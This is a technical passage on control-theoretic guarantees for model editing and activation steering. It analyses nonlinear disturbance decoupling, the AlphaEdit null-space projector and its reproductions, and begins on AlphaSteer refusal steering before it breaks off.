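Lie brackets describe continuous motion, but a network's state changes in discrete steps, one per layer. *Controlled invariance for discrete-time nonlinear systems* (Grizzle, 1985) defines invariant distributions for systems that move in steps and uses them to solve the decoupling problem locally. A local result is harder to use in such systems because a single step can move the state far away.

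Fliegner and Nijmeijer (1996), in *Dynamic Disturbance Decoupling for Nonlinear Discrete-Time Systems*, deal with this by staying close to one reference trajectory. For a language model, a natural reference is the sequence of activations that the unedited model computes on one prompt. Replacing each layer by its Jacobian at those activations gives a linear system with a different matrix at each step. Fliegner and Nijmeijer prove that such a system is decoupled if and only if there is a sequence of subspaces V(k) with

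A(k)V(k) ⊆ V(k + 1)

where each V(k) contains the directions in which the disturbance has just entered and lies in the null space of the readout at that step. For a network whose readout applies only after the last layer, only the last subspace has to lie in the null space.

But this condition concerns the linear approximation along the reference trajectory. Fliegner and Nijmeijer point out that it makes the derivative of the output with respect to the disturbance zero only at the points of that trajectory, while for the nonlinear system the derivative must be zero in a whole neighborhood. They therefore add an assumption about the original system, part of which is that certain derivatives are zero at all states. Their functions are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around every point. On a connected domain, a derivative of an analytic function is either zero everywhere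 or nonzero almost everywhere. A ReLU is not analytic, so its derivative can be zero over a large region and then jump to one.

### Checking the whole path

The linear condition C A_{L−1} ⋯ A_k E = 0 has a direct counterpart for a nonlinear network. Let F be the function that takes the activation at the edited layer to the protected output, including all the layers in between. If the edit adds δ, the output changes by

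D(x) = F(x + δ) − F(x) = ∫₀¹ F′(x + sδ) δ ds

Here s runs from 0 (no edit) to 1 (the full edit), and F′ is the Jacobian of F. By the chain rule,

F′(x + sδ) δ = C A_{L−1}(x_{L−1}(s)) ⋯ A_k(x_k(s)) δ

where x_j(s) is the activation entering layer j when the model runs with a fraction s of the edit. The product has the same form as in the linear case, but each matrix now depends on how much of the edit the developer has applied.

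The output stays the same at every strength up to the full edit if and only if this product is zero all along the path, except possibly at isolated points such as the kinks of ReLUs. A zero product at s = 0 gives only the "exact to first order" guarantee. To protect a set of prompts, the condition must hold along the path from each prompt's activations, with the vectors of all tokens stacked together if the edit changes more than one token's vector.

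If the guarantee only has to hold at full strength, the integral can be zero even though the product is not. For example, adding (0, −2) to (3, 1) gives (3, −1), which has the same length, so dividing by the length gives the same first entry before and after. But adding half of the edit gives (3, 0), and the normalized first entry rises from 0.949 to 1. A guarantee of this kind therefore fails when someone changes the steering strength.

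For a network built only from linear maps and ReLUs, a computer can check one path exactly, because the path crosses a finite number of kinks and the network's derivative is constant between them. Suppose two ReLU neurons receive 1 + d and 1 − d, and the readout is the sum of their outputs. As d rises from 0 to 1, the changes cancel and the sum stays at 2. Beyond d = 1, the second neuron is off and the sum rises with slope 1, reaching 4 at d = 3. Checking the slope only at d = 0 gives 0 and misses this increase.

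### Four small failures

In each example below, d is the size of the edit, and we would predict no change in the protected output if we ignored the nonlinear step.

*Cancellation.* An edit reaches the readout by two paths, one carrying +d and the other −d. In a linear network they add up to zero. If each path passes through a ReLU first, and both neurons start exactly at their thresholds, the readout shifts by

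max(0, d) + max(0, −d) = |d|

Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function does not restore the cancellation. With softplus, log(1 + eᵈ), the readout's derivative with respect to d is zero at d = 0, so the edit passes a first-order check. But the readout still shifts by about 0.0025 at d = 0.1 and by 8.6 at d = 10.

Suppose an edit of size d reaches the readout through a neuron with a threshold, whose output is max(0, d − 1). The readout does not change until d exceeds 1, so all its derivatives at d = 0 are zero, and testing small nonzero edits also reveals no change. At d = 3, the readout has shifted by 2. The safe range also depends on the prompt. If the prompt already contributes 0.9 to the neuron's input, the readout stays unchanged only up to d = 0.1.

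An edit that leaves an entry of the activation unchanged can still change that entry after normalization. Suppose the protected quantity is the first entry after the activation is divided by its length. Adding (0, 4) to (3, 0) keeps the first entry at 3 before normalization but raises the length from 3 to 5, so the normalized first entry falls from 1 to 0.6, a loss of 40 percent. In general, adding a vector orthogonal to the activation and ρ times as long multiplies the normalized value of any linear readout that ignores the added vector by 1/√(1 + ρ²). The percentage loss is the same under RMSNorm, a version used in many language models that divides by the root mean square of the entries. Standard layer normalization also subtracts the mean first, so the same edit changes the normalized activation from (1, −1) to (−1, 1), reversing the sign of the protected entry.

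The effect can begin at first order. Write n for the activation divided by its length. The Jacobian of the division is (I − nnᵀ)/‖x‖, so an edit δ with Cδ = 0 changes the normalized readout at the rate

−(Cn)(n · δ)/‖x‖

This is zero only if the protected readout is already zero or the edit is orthogonal to the activation, so making the edit orthogonal to the readout is not enough.

If softmax is applied to two tokens that both have a score of 0, each has a probability of one half. An edit that raises only the unprotected token's score by d still lowers the protected token's probability to 1/(1 + eᵈ), because the probabilities must add up to one. In general, the derivative of one token's probability with respect to another token's score is minus the product of their probabilities, which is never zero. An edit can therefore make both "yes" and "no" unlikely even if a developer protects the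 difference between their logits. Softmax has the same effect inside attention, where a higher score for one token reduces the weight on the others. The steering method SKOP is designed to avoid this problem in attention.

| Edit size d | Sum of two ReLUs | ReLU with threshold 1 | Normalized first entry | Protected token's probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.475 |
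| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.949 | 0.269 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.018 |

At d = 0.1, the normalized entry has shrunk by less than 0.1%, so a small trial edit would make a larger one look safe too.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in real language models, where two orthogonal directions can still affect each other under intervention.

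### ReLU networks as switching systems

For a given network input, each ReLU neuron is either on and passes its own input through, or off and outputs zero. While the pattern of on and off neurons stays the same, the network is linear apart from constant offsets, and the linear theory applies exactly. But an edit can change the pattern. One method for provably repairing small networks, described later, freezes it.

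Control engineers study systems that switch between several linear laws, called modes. *Disturbance Decoupling of Switched Linear Systems* (Yurtseven, Heemels and Camlibel, 2010) gives an example with two modes in which the disturbance never affects the readout as long as the system stays in one mode. In mode 1, the disturbance accumulates in the second entry of the state and the readout is the first entry. In mode 2, the disturbance accumulates in the first entry and the readout is the second. If the system switches from mode 1 to mode 2, the readout immediately contains the disturbance accumulated in the second entry.

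Yurtseven and colleagues prove that a system that can switch between modes in any order is protected from the disturbance if and only if a single subspace V is invariant under every mode's matrix, contains every mode's disturbance directions, and lies in the null space of every readout. In the example, the disturbance directions span the whole plane, but the null spaces of the two readouts share only the zero vector, so no such V exists.

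When corrections are available and can depend on the active mode, V only has to be controlled invariant for every mode. The condition is stricter if one feedback rule has to serve all modes. Zattoni's *Stability issues in disturbance decoupling for switching linear systems* covers systems that move in steps, as networks do. When the controller can measure the disturbance, each mode's disturbance directions must lie in the common subspace plus that mode's control directions. This is the switching version of Im E ⊆ V* + Im B.

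At first sight, these conditions are impossible to check for a neural network, because a layer with 100 ReLUs can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. But the patterns have a structure that makes the check easy. Write a residual layer with m neurons and no normalization as

x_next = x + Σ bᵢ max(0, aᵢ · x + cᵢ)

where aᵢ holds the weights into neuron i, bᵢ holds the weights out of it, and cᵢ is a constant. For a given pattern, the Jacobian is the identity plus the sum of bᵢaᵢᵀ over the neurons that are on. If V is invariant under every pattern, it must be invariant when only neuron i is on, so bᵢ(aᵢ · v) must lie in V for every v in V. Each neuron therefore has to meet at least one of these requirements:

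- aᵢ is orthogonal to V, so a deviation in V does not change the neuron's input.
- bᵢ lies in V, so any change in the neuron's output stays in V.

Conversely, if every neuron meets one of them, V is invariant under all patterns. A developer can therefore replace 2¹⁰⁰ tests with 100.

Testing all patterns may be stricter than necessary, because some may never occur. The switching signal of Yurtseven and colleagues comes from outside and can take any order, whereas a network's activations determine its pattern. *A geometric approach to multi-modal and multi-agent systems* (Everts, 2016) explains that state-dependent switching is harder to analyze because the states that a disturbance can reach no longer form a subspace and may not even form a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points).

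Everts and Camlibel, in *When is a linear multi-modal system disturbance decoupled?*, give separate necessary and sufficient conditions for this case. Under mild assumptions, a necessary condition is that the disturbance has no effect on the readout if the system stays in any one mode. A sufficient condition is that one subspace is invariant under all modes, has no effect on the readout, and contains both the disturbance directions and the range of the difference between any two modes' matrices. The last requirement matters because a disturbance can trigger a switch to a mode that may treat the rest of the state differently.

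ReLU layers are continuous, so the formulas on both sides of a kink agree there. Everts and Camlibel note in *The disturbance decoupling problem for continuous piecewise affine systems* (2014) that the requirement on differences is unnecessary for continuous systems with linear pieces. Even then, the necessary and sufficient conditions do not always coincide. They do for continuous systems with only two modes, where switching depends on a single linear quantity, but there is no such general test for a layer with many neurons.

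### Why blocked paths survive and cancellations do not

The two requirements on each neuron remain sufficient if we replace the ReLU with any other function. If a neuron's input does not change, neither does its output. If its output changes only along V, the deviation stays in V. Both cases block a path, as in Lebon and Altafini's graph condition, but with directions in place of individual nodes.

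A cancellation depends on the slopes of the paths, and nonlinear functions change slopes. Consider a network with 4,096 inputs, one hidden layer and one protected output:

y = Σ wᵢ max(0, aᵢ · x + cᵢ)

If the neurons were linear, an edit in direction v would be invisible whenever Σ wᵢ(aᵢ · v) = 0, a single equation that rules out at most one direction. With ReLUs, at an input where only neuron i is at its threshold, the slope of y along v changes by wᵢ(aᵢ · v) as neuron i switches on. This change must be zero if v is invisible on both sides of the threshold.

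The same argument applies to every neuron with a nonzero input vector aᵢ and a nonzero output weight, provided that no two of them have the same threshold surface. The edit direction v must then satisfy aᵢ · v = 0 for each of these neurons. If there are at least 4,096 of them and their input vectors span the input space, only v = 0 leaves the output unchanged on all inputs.

Corrections also become harder to compute. In the chain 1 → 2 → 3 of the linear theory, the correction at node 2 was −d. Suppose node 2 instead receives max(0, x₁). If x₁ = −1 and d = 3, the contribution to node 2 rises from 0 to 2, so the correct adjustment is −2. The linear rule gives −3, and a correction based on the slope at the unedited activation gives 0. A nonlinear correction therefore has to account for both the original activation and the edit.

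Restoring node 2 to its value from an unedited run always works, because node 3 then receives exactly what it received before. Getting that value requires running both models, which roughly doubles the computation. But if the blocking set is an entire layer, restoring it also erases the edit's intended effect on everything after that layer.

### What remains blocked in a transformer

Transformers have few paths that usefully block an edit's effects. The residual connection copies a change in any entry of the hidden state to the next layer, so the change remains unless a later layer removes it. If the edit also changes the scale by which RMSNorm divides, it rescales every nonzero entry that the next attention or feed-forward step receives, so a neuron can respond to the edit even if its input weights are orthogonal to it. Attention then passes the change to later tokens.

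An edit could preserve the scale by moving the activation along a curved path. Turning (3, 4, 0) into (3, 0, 4), for example, preserves the length and the first entry. But attention and feed-forward layers also respond to the second and third entries, so the vectors they add may change the first entry.

In models that subtract the mean during normalization, adding the same number to every entry of a token's vector has no effect after the subtraction. If every attention step, feed-forward step and final readout receives only normalized activations, this edit cannot change the model's output on any prompt. It is therefore safe for the protected behavior, but it cannot change refusals either. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean, so the same edit can affect the output of models that use it.

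Token order provides a more useful guarantee. Attention draws only on the current and earlier tokens, so steering that begins at one token cannot change the logits at earlier tokens. This guarantee is exact and holds for all weights and nonlinear functions. It protects text the model has already produced, but not the rest of its answer.

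## AlphaEdit: weight edits that ignore protected inputs

AlphaEdit is the best-known method that aims for an input-side guarantee in language models. With such a guarantee, the edit would produce no change for the nonlinear layers to transform on protected prompts. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method to correct facts and suggest that the same projection could improve safety without degrading other abilities. The algebra is the same for both purposes, but their experiments edit facts.

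### A layer as a store of keys and values

AlphaEdit changes the second matrix of a feed-forward step. Call this matrix W, and call its input for one token the key k:

k = σ(W_in Norm(a)), v = Wk

Here a is the activation that enters the feed-forward step, W_in is the first matrix, and σ is the nonlinearity between the two matrices. The value v is what the layer adds to the residual stream. On this view, W works like a memory. At the last token of "Michael Jordan", the key identifies the subject, and the value adds information such as his sport. Because σ comes before W, adding Δ to W changes the value by exactly Δk. Keys have more entries than residual stream vectors (14,336 versus 4,096 in Llama-3-8B).

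AlphaEdit modifies MEMIT, a method introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022). That paper first identifies the layers that matter most when a model recalls a fact. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, these are layers 3 to 8. For each new fact, MEMIT uses gradient descent to find a vector that, when added to the residual stream at the subject's last token, makes the model give the new answer. Each of the chosen layers then has to supply a share of that vector.

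Within one layer, let the columns of K₁ be the keys of the new facts, and let the columns of R be the changes in value that they need. Let the columns of K₀ be keys for existing knowledge. MEMIT chooses the Δ that minimizes

‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + λ‖ΔK₀‖²

The first term measures how badly the layer stores the new facts, and the second how much it disturbs the old ones. This is a least-squares problem with the solution

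Δ = R K₁ᵀ (λK₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

MEMIT's predecessor, ROME, edits one fact at a time. ROME requires the layer to store the new fact exactly and, under that constraint, minimizes the disturbance to the layer's other outputs, whereas MEMIT balances that disturbance against the error in storing new facts (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, 2024).

MEMIT works well for one large batch of edits but less well for repeated edits. After Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one batch, the model gave the new answer for 96.7% of them, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) reports that when MEMIT was used to edit GPT-J one fact at a time, the model's scores on neighboring facts fell continuously.

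### The projector and the update

AlphaEdit forbids the disturbance that MEMIT only discourages. It finds the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalue zero, makes them the columns of a matrix B, and sets P = BBᵀ. If u is one of these eigenvectors, then

‖K₀ᵀu‖² = uᵀK₀K₀ᵀu = 0

so u is orthogonal to every protected key. The detour through K₀K₀ᵀ saves computation. Fang and colleagues build K₀ from 100,000 facts drawn from Wikipedia, but K₀K₀ᵀ has only as many rows and columns as a key has entries.

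The method then looks for the best edit of the form ΔP. It drops MEMIT's second term, which would now be zero, and adds a penalty on the size of the edit and another on changes to facts from earlier edits. If K_p holds the keys of those earlier facts, the result is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ P (AP + βI)⁻¹, where A = K₁K₁ᵀ + K_pK_pᵀ

The number β sets the strength of the size penalty. It is not obvious from this formula that ΔK₀ = 0, because P is not the last factor. But P(AP + βI) = (PAP + βI)P, which lets us move P to the end:

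Δ = R K₁ᵀ (PAP + βI)⁻¹ P

*FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) proves that every AlphaEdit update has the form Δ = DP for some matrix D. Since PK₀ = 0, it follows that ΔK₀ = 0. Facts from earlier edits get weaker protection, because the penalty on changing them can only make the changes small.

### Why the guarantee survives later layers

Suppose we edit W in one or more layers. For a protected prompt, let k_{l,t} be the key that the unedited model computes at layer l and token t. If

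Δ_l k_{l,t} = 0

for every edited layer l and every token t of the prompt, then the edited model computes exactly the same activations and logits on that prompt as the unedited model.

The proof is by induction on the layers. Both models start from the same token vectors. Assume that all activations entering layer l match. Then attention gives the same result in both models, so the keys at layer l also match. An unedited layer therefore gives the same output in both models. An edited layer does too, because its output at token t is (W_l + Δ_l)k_{l,t} = W_l k_{l,t}. All activations entering layer l + 1 therefore match, and by induction so do the logits.

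Each step uses only the fact that a function gives the same output for the same input, so the result holds for any nonlinear function and for edits of any size. It also holds across successive edits. Protected prompts keep producing the same keys, so a developer can record K₀ once, before the first edit. The keys for new facts can change, because an edit to layer 4 may change the input to layer 5. MEMIT therefore edits the layers from lowest to highest and recomputes those keys after editing each layer.

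Fang and colleagues describe a K₀ with one column per fact, which does not meet the every-token condition. If a prompt has ten tokens and K₀ contains the key of only one, the edit can change the values at the other nine.

Adding edits that have this guarantee preserves it, since D₁P + D₂P = (D₁ + D₂)P. More complicated ways of combining them can break it. Sugawara and Okada consider several institutions that each edit a shared model without revealing their facts. An existing merging rule multiplies each institution's update on the right by a weighting matrix M, which gives DPM. M acts on a protected key before P does, and it can move the key out of the space that P deletes. With 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL split among ten institutions, about 14% of the merged update, measured by its norm, lay outside the supposed null space. Edit success was 79.7%, compared with 97.1% when one party made all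 the edits. A plain average would have kept the guarantee, because scaling an update does not change which vectors it sends to zero.

### Which keys an edit can still change

Under an exact guarantee, a developer can give a key k a new value if and only if k lies outside the span of the protected keys. If k is inside the span, then k = K₀c for some vector c, and Δk = ΔK₀c = 0 for every permitted Δ. If k is outside, Pk is not zero, and the update

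Δ = r(Pk)ᵀ / ‖Pk‖²

adds exactly r to the value at k and nothing at any protected key. If the protected keys span the whole space, P is zero and the only permitted edit is Δ = 0.

Suppose we protect the keys (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The projector then keeps only the third entry of each key. To change the layer's output for the key (1, 0, 1) by r, we can add r times the third entry to the output. We can't edit (1, 1, 0), because it is the sum of the two protected keys.

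The edit also affects keys on neither list. At (1, 0, 0.1), close to the protected key (1, 0, 0), the value changes by 0.1r, a tenth of the edit. In general, the value at an unlisted key q changes by r(Pk · Pq)/‖Pk‖².

This leakage becomes much worse if the new key is almost inside the protected span. To add r at (1, 0, 0.01), the layer has to add 100r times the third entry, so the value at (1, 0, 0.1) changes by 10r. The size penalty β prevents this. For a single new key, AlphaEdit's update is

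Δ = r(Pk)ᵀ / (β + ‖Pk‖²)

With β = 0.01, the change at (1, 0, 0.1) drops from 10r to about 0.1r, but the edited key receives only about 1% of the intended change. The penalty keeps the edit small by not storing new facts that are too hard to separate from the protected ones.

Developers want an edit to spread to some unlisted keys so that it also works on paraphrases, but the spread can fall short. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, used AlphaEdit to change facts in Llama-3.1-8B through English prompts and then asked about them in other languages. The model preferred the new answer in 97.0% of cases in English, 89.6% in German, 58.7% in Hindi and 54.1% in Urdu. Hindi and Urdu keys overlapped little with the English ones, but the analysis found a larger obstacle in the values. The change that would produce the right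 answer in Hindi points in a different direction from the English one. A refusal edit computed from English requests could fail on the same requests in Hindi for similar reasons.

### When the null space is only approximate

A sample of 100,000 keys can easily span a space of 14,336 dimensions. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that K₀K₀ᵀ is typically full rank, so it has no zero eigenvalues. The exact null space then contains only the zero vector, and the theorem permits no edit. AlphaEdit avoids this problem by treating small eigenvalues as zero. Fang and colleagues give the cutoff as 0.01, and Liu and colleagues give it as 0.02.

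If we add a third protected key, (0, 0, 0.1), to the earlier example, the eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ become 1, 1 and 0.01. The smallest is below the cutoff, so AlphaEdit still treats the third direction as free. An edit that changes the value at (1, 0, 1) by r therefore changes the value at the new protected key by 0.1r. Ten such edits in the same direction change it by r in total.

MEMIT's approach can leak less than projection. When K₀K₀ᵀ has full rank, ROME's update minimizes total leakage, ‖ΔK₀‖, among all updates that store one new fact exactly. In the example, ROME's total leakage is 0.0995‖r‖, and the projected edit's is 0.1‖r‖. MEMIT can go lower still by storing the fact slightly inexactly. Projection can therefore leak less than these methods on the sampled keys only by storing less of the new fact.

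The cutoff does give a bound. Let u_i be the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ and μ_i their eigenvalues. A projected edit is zero along every u_i with an eigenvalue above the cutoff τ, so

‖ΔK₀‖² = Σ μ_i ‖Δu_i‖² ≤ τ‖Δ‖²

With τ = 0.02, the leakage is at most 0.14 times the size of the total weight change. If K₀K₀ᵀ is an average over keys and not a sum, the same bound applies to the root-mean-square change per key. In practice, AlphaEdit therefore guarantees only a bound on leakage, which is useful only while the accumulated edits remain small. The bound also covers only the edited layer. A small leak at layer 4 changes the protected keys at layer 5, so the induction no longer works.

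Liu and colleagues measured leakage, ‖ΔK₀‖, while making 2,000 edits, one at a time, to Llama-3-8B. AlphaEdit's leakage grew throughout and was often larger than MEMIT's. They also explain why it helps to penalize changes to earlier edits, an approach they call history-aware editing. Without this penalty, edits with similar keys keep adding to the weights in the same directions. They prove that the penalty makes the total weight change smaller, provided that no two updates point in opposing directions. The smaller change protects old knowledge as well as earlier edits. Other ways to shrink the weight change, such as doubling MEMIT's λ, reduce editing performance more.

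The repaired method, BetaEdit, keeps the projector but brings back MEMIT's penalty λ‖ΔK₀‖², because that term is not actually zero. It also recomputes the projector every 1,000 edits from K₀ and the keys of earlier edits. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on CounterFact, a benchmark in which each edit inserts a deliberately false fact. Efficacy is the percentage of edits for which the new answer is the model's top choice. Specificity is the percentage of unrelated questions for which the correct answer is the top choice. It was about 22% before editing. All three methods include the history penalty.

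| Method | 300 edits: efficacy / specificity | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEMIT | 99.3 / 21.5 | 87.1 / 14.4 | 0 / 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 / 19.4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| BetaEdit | 96.8 / 19.0 | 89.0 / 15.1 | 73.2 / 10.2 |

Of the three, only BetaEdit still works after 10,000 edits, with the model scoring 57.4 on MMLU, compared with 10.0 for collapsed models. Removing either the leakage penalty or the refreshed projector caused Llama's efficacy to fall to zero by 5,000 edits. But BetaEdit does not keep unrelated facts unchanged, since specificity fell by more than half. The collapse also depends on the model, as AlphaEdit still had an efficacy of 82.6% on GPT-J after 10,000 edits.

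The repair also works best when each edit concerns a different subject, as in these benchmarks. When Liu and colleagues attached the edits to the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is", the edits interfered with one another. Even with the history penalty, Llama's efficacy was 54.7% after 300 edits, and the model had collapsed by 2,000 edits. This is a concern for safety edits, because harmful requests on many topics neither share one subject nor each have a distinct one.

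### An independent test

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the published code on the three original models, with 2,000 edits in batches of 100. They used the original, more lenient scoring of CounterFact. Under this scoring, an edit succeeds if the new answer is more likely than the old one, and a neighboring fact survives if its correct answer is more likely than the inserted one. A model that has lost all relevant knowledge would score about 50%.

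The main results held up. On Llama-3-8B, efficacy was 99.3%, compared with the 98.9% that Fang and colleagues reported. Specificity fell from 89.5% before editing to 69.0% after it, close to the 67.9% in the original experiments. It also fell from 83.4% to 75.7% on GPT-J and from 78.1% to 66.1% on GPT-2 XL. In the original experiments, AlphaEdit had higher specificity than MEMIT, which left Llama at 51.6%, but a loss of 20 points means that AlphaEdit still substantially affected neighboring facts. These facts are not necessarily in K₀, so even an exact projector might not have protected them.

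Suresh and Hariharan then continued to 10,000 edits. At 5,000, efficacy on CounterFact was between 48% and 49% for all four models tested, no better than chance. At 10,000, it was 97.8% for GPT-J and 69.4% for Llama-3-8B, while the other two models stayed near 48%. Leakage that only accumulates would not produce such a recovery, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it is real. Liu and colleagues measured an efficacy of 95.9% for GPT-J at 5,000 edits on their stricter test, so GPT-J's drop at that point may be an artifact. The decline of Llama-3-8B has more support, because its F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 on MMLU by 10,000 edits, and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on the reading test BoolQ.

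They also ran XSTest, including its unsafe prompts, which a model should refuse. Llama-3-8B had the best score of the four models until about 5,000 edits, when its score dropped sharply to the level of the others. The edits changed ordinary facts, so a long series of edits can damage a model's refusals even when none of them concerns safety.

Edited models often wrote incoherent text, even when they scored well on individual facts. Suresh and Hariharan traced part of this to a possible fault in the text-generation code. Replacing that code improved the output of unedited models, but edited models still wrote incoherently. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the code or the edits caused the remaining problem. In either case, comparing the probabilities of two answers would not reveal the incoherence.

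The method did not transfer to every newer model. It worked on Qwen2.5-3B, where efficacy was 99.8% and specificity fell only from 84.0% to 80.0%. On Gemma-2-2B, efficacy was 45.3% and specificity fell from 86.1% to 55.2%. The method also failed on Phi-3, but the unedited model already scored close to chance, so that result is weak evidence about the projector.

Suresh and Hariharan tentatively blame an extra normalization step in Gemma 2, between the feed-forward matrix and the residual stream, which they suggest invalidates the assumptions behind the null-space projection. If Δk = 0, this step receives exactly Wk, as before, so it cannot break exact protection. But it can prevent the edit from working, because AlphaEdit assumes that a change to the layer's output reaches the residual stream unaltered, whereas RMSNorm gives every vector the same length before applying its learned scales.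 If the target value has a different length, no change to W can produce it. A failed search for such a value could lead to large weight changes, which would affect protected inputs more because the projector is only approximate.

### What the projector contributes

*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) removed the projector to test whether it was mainly responsible for preserving old knowledge, even though it is approximate. The paper first examined the projector for Llama-3-8B and found it almost identical to the identity matrix, because only a few dozen eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ exceeded the cutoff. A projector that removes 50 of 14,336 directions, for example, leaves 99.7% of them available for edits.

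This does not prove that the projector is useless, since it removes the directions in which the protected keys are largest. Yang and colleagues provide stronger evidence by comparing AlphaEdit with and without the projector, applying the size penalty equally in both cases. The scores for efficacy, paraphrases and specificity were almost the same over most of the range of penalties.

Changing the size penalty had a much larger effect. At β = 10⁻⁵, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing continued, and performance collapsed. The updates stayed bounded at β = 10⁻³ and above, and the exact value mattered little within that range. On Llama, the average of the three scores was 87.7 at β = 1 and 88.5 at β = 10⁻³.

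Yang and colleagues also lowered the cutoff, so that the projector removed more directions. Specificity improved, but efficacy and performance on paraphrases dropped sharply. The single-key formula explains the drop. The layer stores a share ‖Pk‖²/(β + ‖Pk‖²) of the edit, and every direction that P removes can shorten Pk. The keys of new facts evidently have much in common with those of old facts, so protecting the old facts more strictly makes the new ones harder to write. Yang and colleagues therefore drop the projector in their own method, FisherEdit, and penalize changes to each weight according to its estimated importance.

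### Reconciling the results

The three studies appear to disagree about how well AlphaEdit works, but they used different numbers of edits and different definitions of success.

| Study | Edits | Batch size | Condition for success | Efficacy on Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,000 | 100 | New answer beats old one | 99.8% |
| Suresh and Hariharan | 2,000 | 100 | New answer beats old one | 99.3% |
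| Suresh and Hariharan | 5,000 | 100 | New answer beats old one | 49.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | 5,000 | 1 | New answer is top choice | 0% |

The scores of 49% and 0% at 5,000 edits reflect the same kind of failure. A collapsed model almost never ranks the right word first, but it still picks the right answer about half the time when the test compares only two.

The bound on leakage depends on the cutoff and on the total size of the weight change. The default cutoff leaves almost all directions open, so the weight change has to stay small. Over 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit's size penalty keeps it small enough, and Yang and colleagues found that removing the projector makes little difference. Over thousands more, the updates add up, and nothing in AlphaEdit limits their effect on K₀. Liu and colleagues address this by restoring the penalty on ‖ΔK₀‖.

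Liu and colleagues found that refreshing the projector was essential, while Yang and colleagues found that the projector barely mattered, but their projectors differ. BetaEdit's also covers the keys of earlier edits, and it applies the cutoff of 0.02 after multiplying K₀K₀ᵀ by λ. With λ = 500, one of the values Liu and colleagues tried, this is equivalent to a cutoff of 0.00004 on K₀K₀ᵀ alone. If their code follows this formula, BetaEdit protects far more directions than AlphaEdit does by default. It will also reach the spanning limit sooner, since each earlier fact can use up another of the 14,336 dimensions.

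A developer who needs exact protection can instead shorten the list. If each protected prompt and its answer total 100 tokens, 50 prompts use at most 5,000 of the 14,336 dimensions in a Llama-3-8B key and leave the rest for edits, while 144 prompts could fill the whole space. As long as the tokens don't fill the space, K₀K₀ᵀ has true zero eigenvalues and the theorem applies up to rounding error. But a shorter list leaves more of the model's other behavior unprotected. When Fang and colleagues computed K₀ from a tenth of their data, efficacy on Llama-3-8B fell from 98.9% to 95.2%, and specificity fell from 67.9% to 56.1%.

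## AlphaSteer: refusal steering meant to vanish on harmless prompts

AlphaSteer uses AlphaEdit's projection to set how strongly it steers each prompt. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), including AlphaEdit's first author, Junfeng Fang, designed it to push harmful prompts toward refusal while adding almost nothing to harmless ones. They report that it made models much safer against several kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) without compromising general capabilities. In 2026, other researchers confirmed much of the safety gain in their tests but also found clear losses on harmless prompts.

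### One vector for every prompt

Simple refusal steering adds αr to the activation h on every prompt, harmful or not. A common way to find the refusal vector r is to run the model on harmful prompts, average the activations for the prompts it refuses, and subtract the average for those it answers.

At high strengths, the prompt stops affecting the output. If a normalization step follows, it divides h + αr by its length, so the result approaches r/‖r‖ as α grows, regardless of h. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyzes a simplified model of next-token prediction and describes a similar breakdown, in which the output no longer depends on the prompt or almost all the probability falls on a few tokens. It recommends choosing α below that point, subject to a limit on the loss of quality.

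Refusal steering does damage well before the breakdown. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail et al., 2026) tested a fixed refusal vector added to the middle half of Gemma-3-4B's layers. The refusal rate on harmful prompts rose from 18.2% to 87.1%, but the model answered only 28.4% of harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones, down from 98.8%. Its MMLU score fell from 58.4 to 41.2.

### How AlphaSteer sets the push

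AlphaSteer replaces αr with αΔh, where Δ is a matrix fitted separately at each steered layer. Canesse and colleagues, who implemented the method for their tests, describe three steps.

The first step computes r as above, from activations at the last token of each prompt. This assumes that the refused and answered prompts differ mainly in whether the model refuses. If the refused prompts are mostly about weapons and the answered ones mostly about hacking, r also contains the difference between those topics. This is a risk for Llama-3.1-8B, where 58% of the failures that Canesse and colleagues confirmed by hand concerned computer attacks.

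The second step builds the projector P. The columns of H_b are last-token activations on harmless prompts. AlphaSteer builds P from H_bH_bᵀ as AlphaEdit does from K₀K₀ᵀ, but keeps the eigenvectors with the smallest p percent of eigenvalues. This assumes that the sample represents the harmless prompts people will write, and that those prompts' activations lie almost entirely in the directions that P deletes.

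The third step is a regression. Let the columns of H_m be last-token activations on N harmful prompts, and let R contain N copies of r. AlphaSteer looks for a matrix of the form Δ = MP that minimizes

‖MPH_m − R‖² + β‖MP‖²

The first term asks Δ to turn every harmful activation into r, and the second penalizes large matrices. The solution is

M = R H_mᵀ P (P H_m H_mᵀ P + βP)⁺

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix on the directions that the matrix does not delete. The regression can succeed only if harmful activations still have something in common after P has removed the harmless directions.

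The result is simpler than it looks. All the columns of R are the same, so R = r1ᵀ, where 1 is a column of N ones. Substituting this into the solution gives Δ = rwᵀ, with

w = (P H_m H_mᵀ P + βP)⁺ P H_m 1

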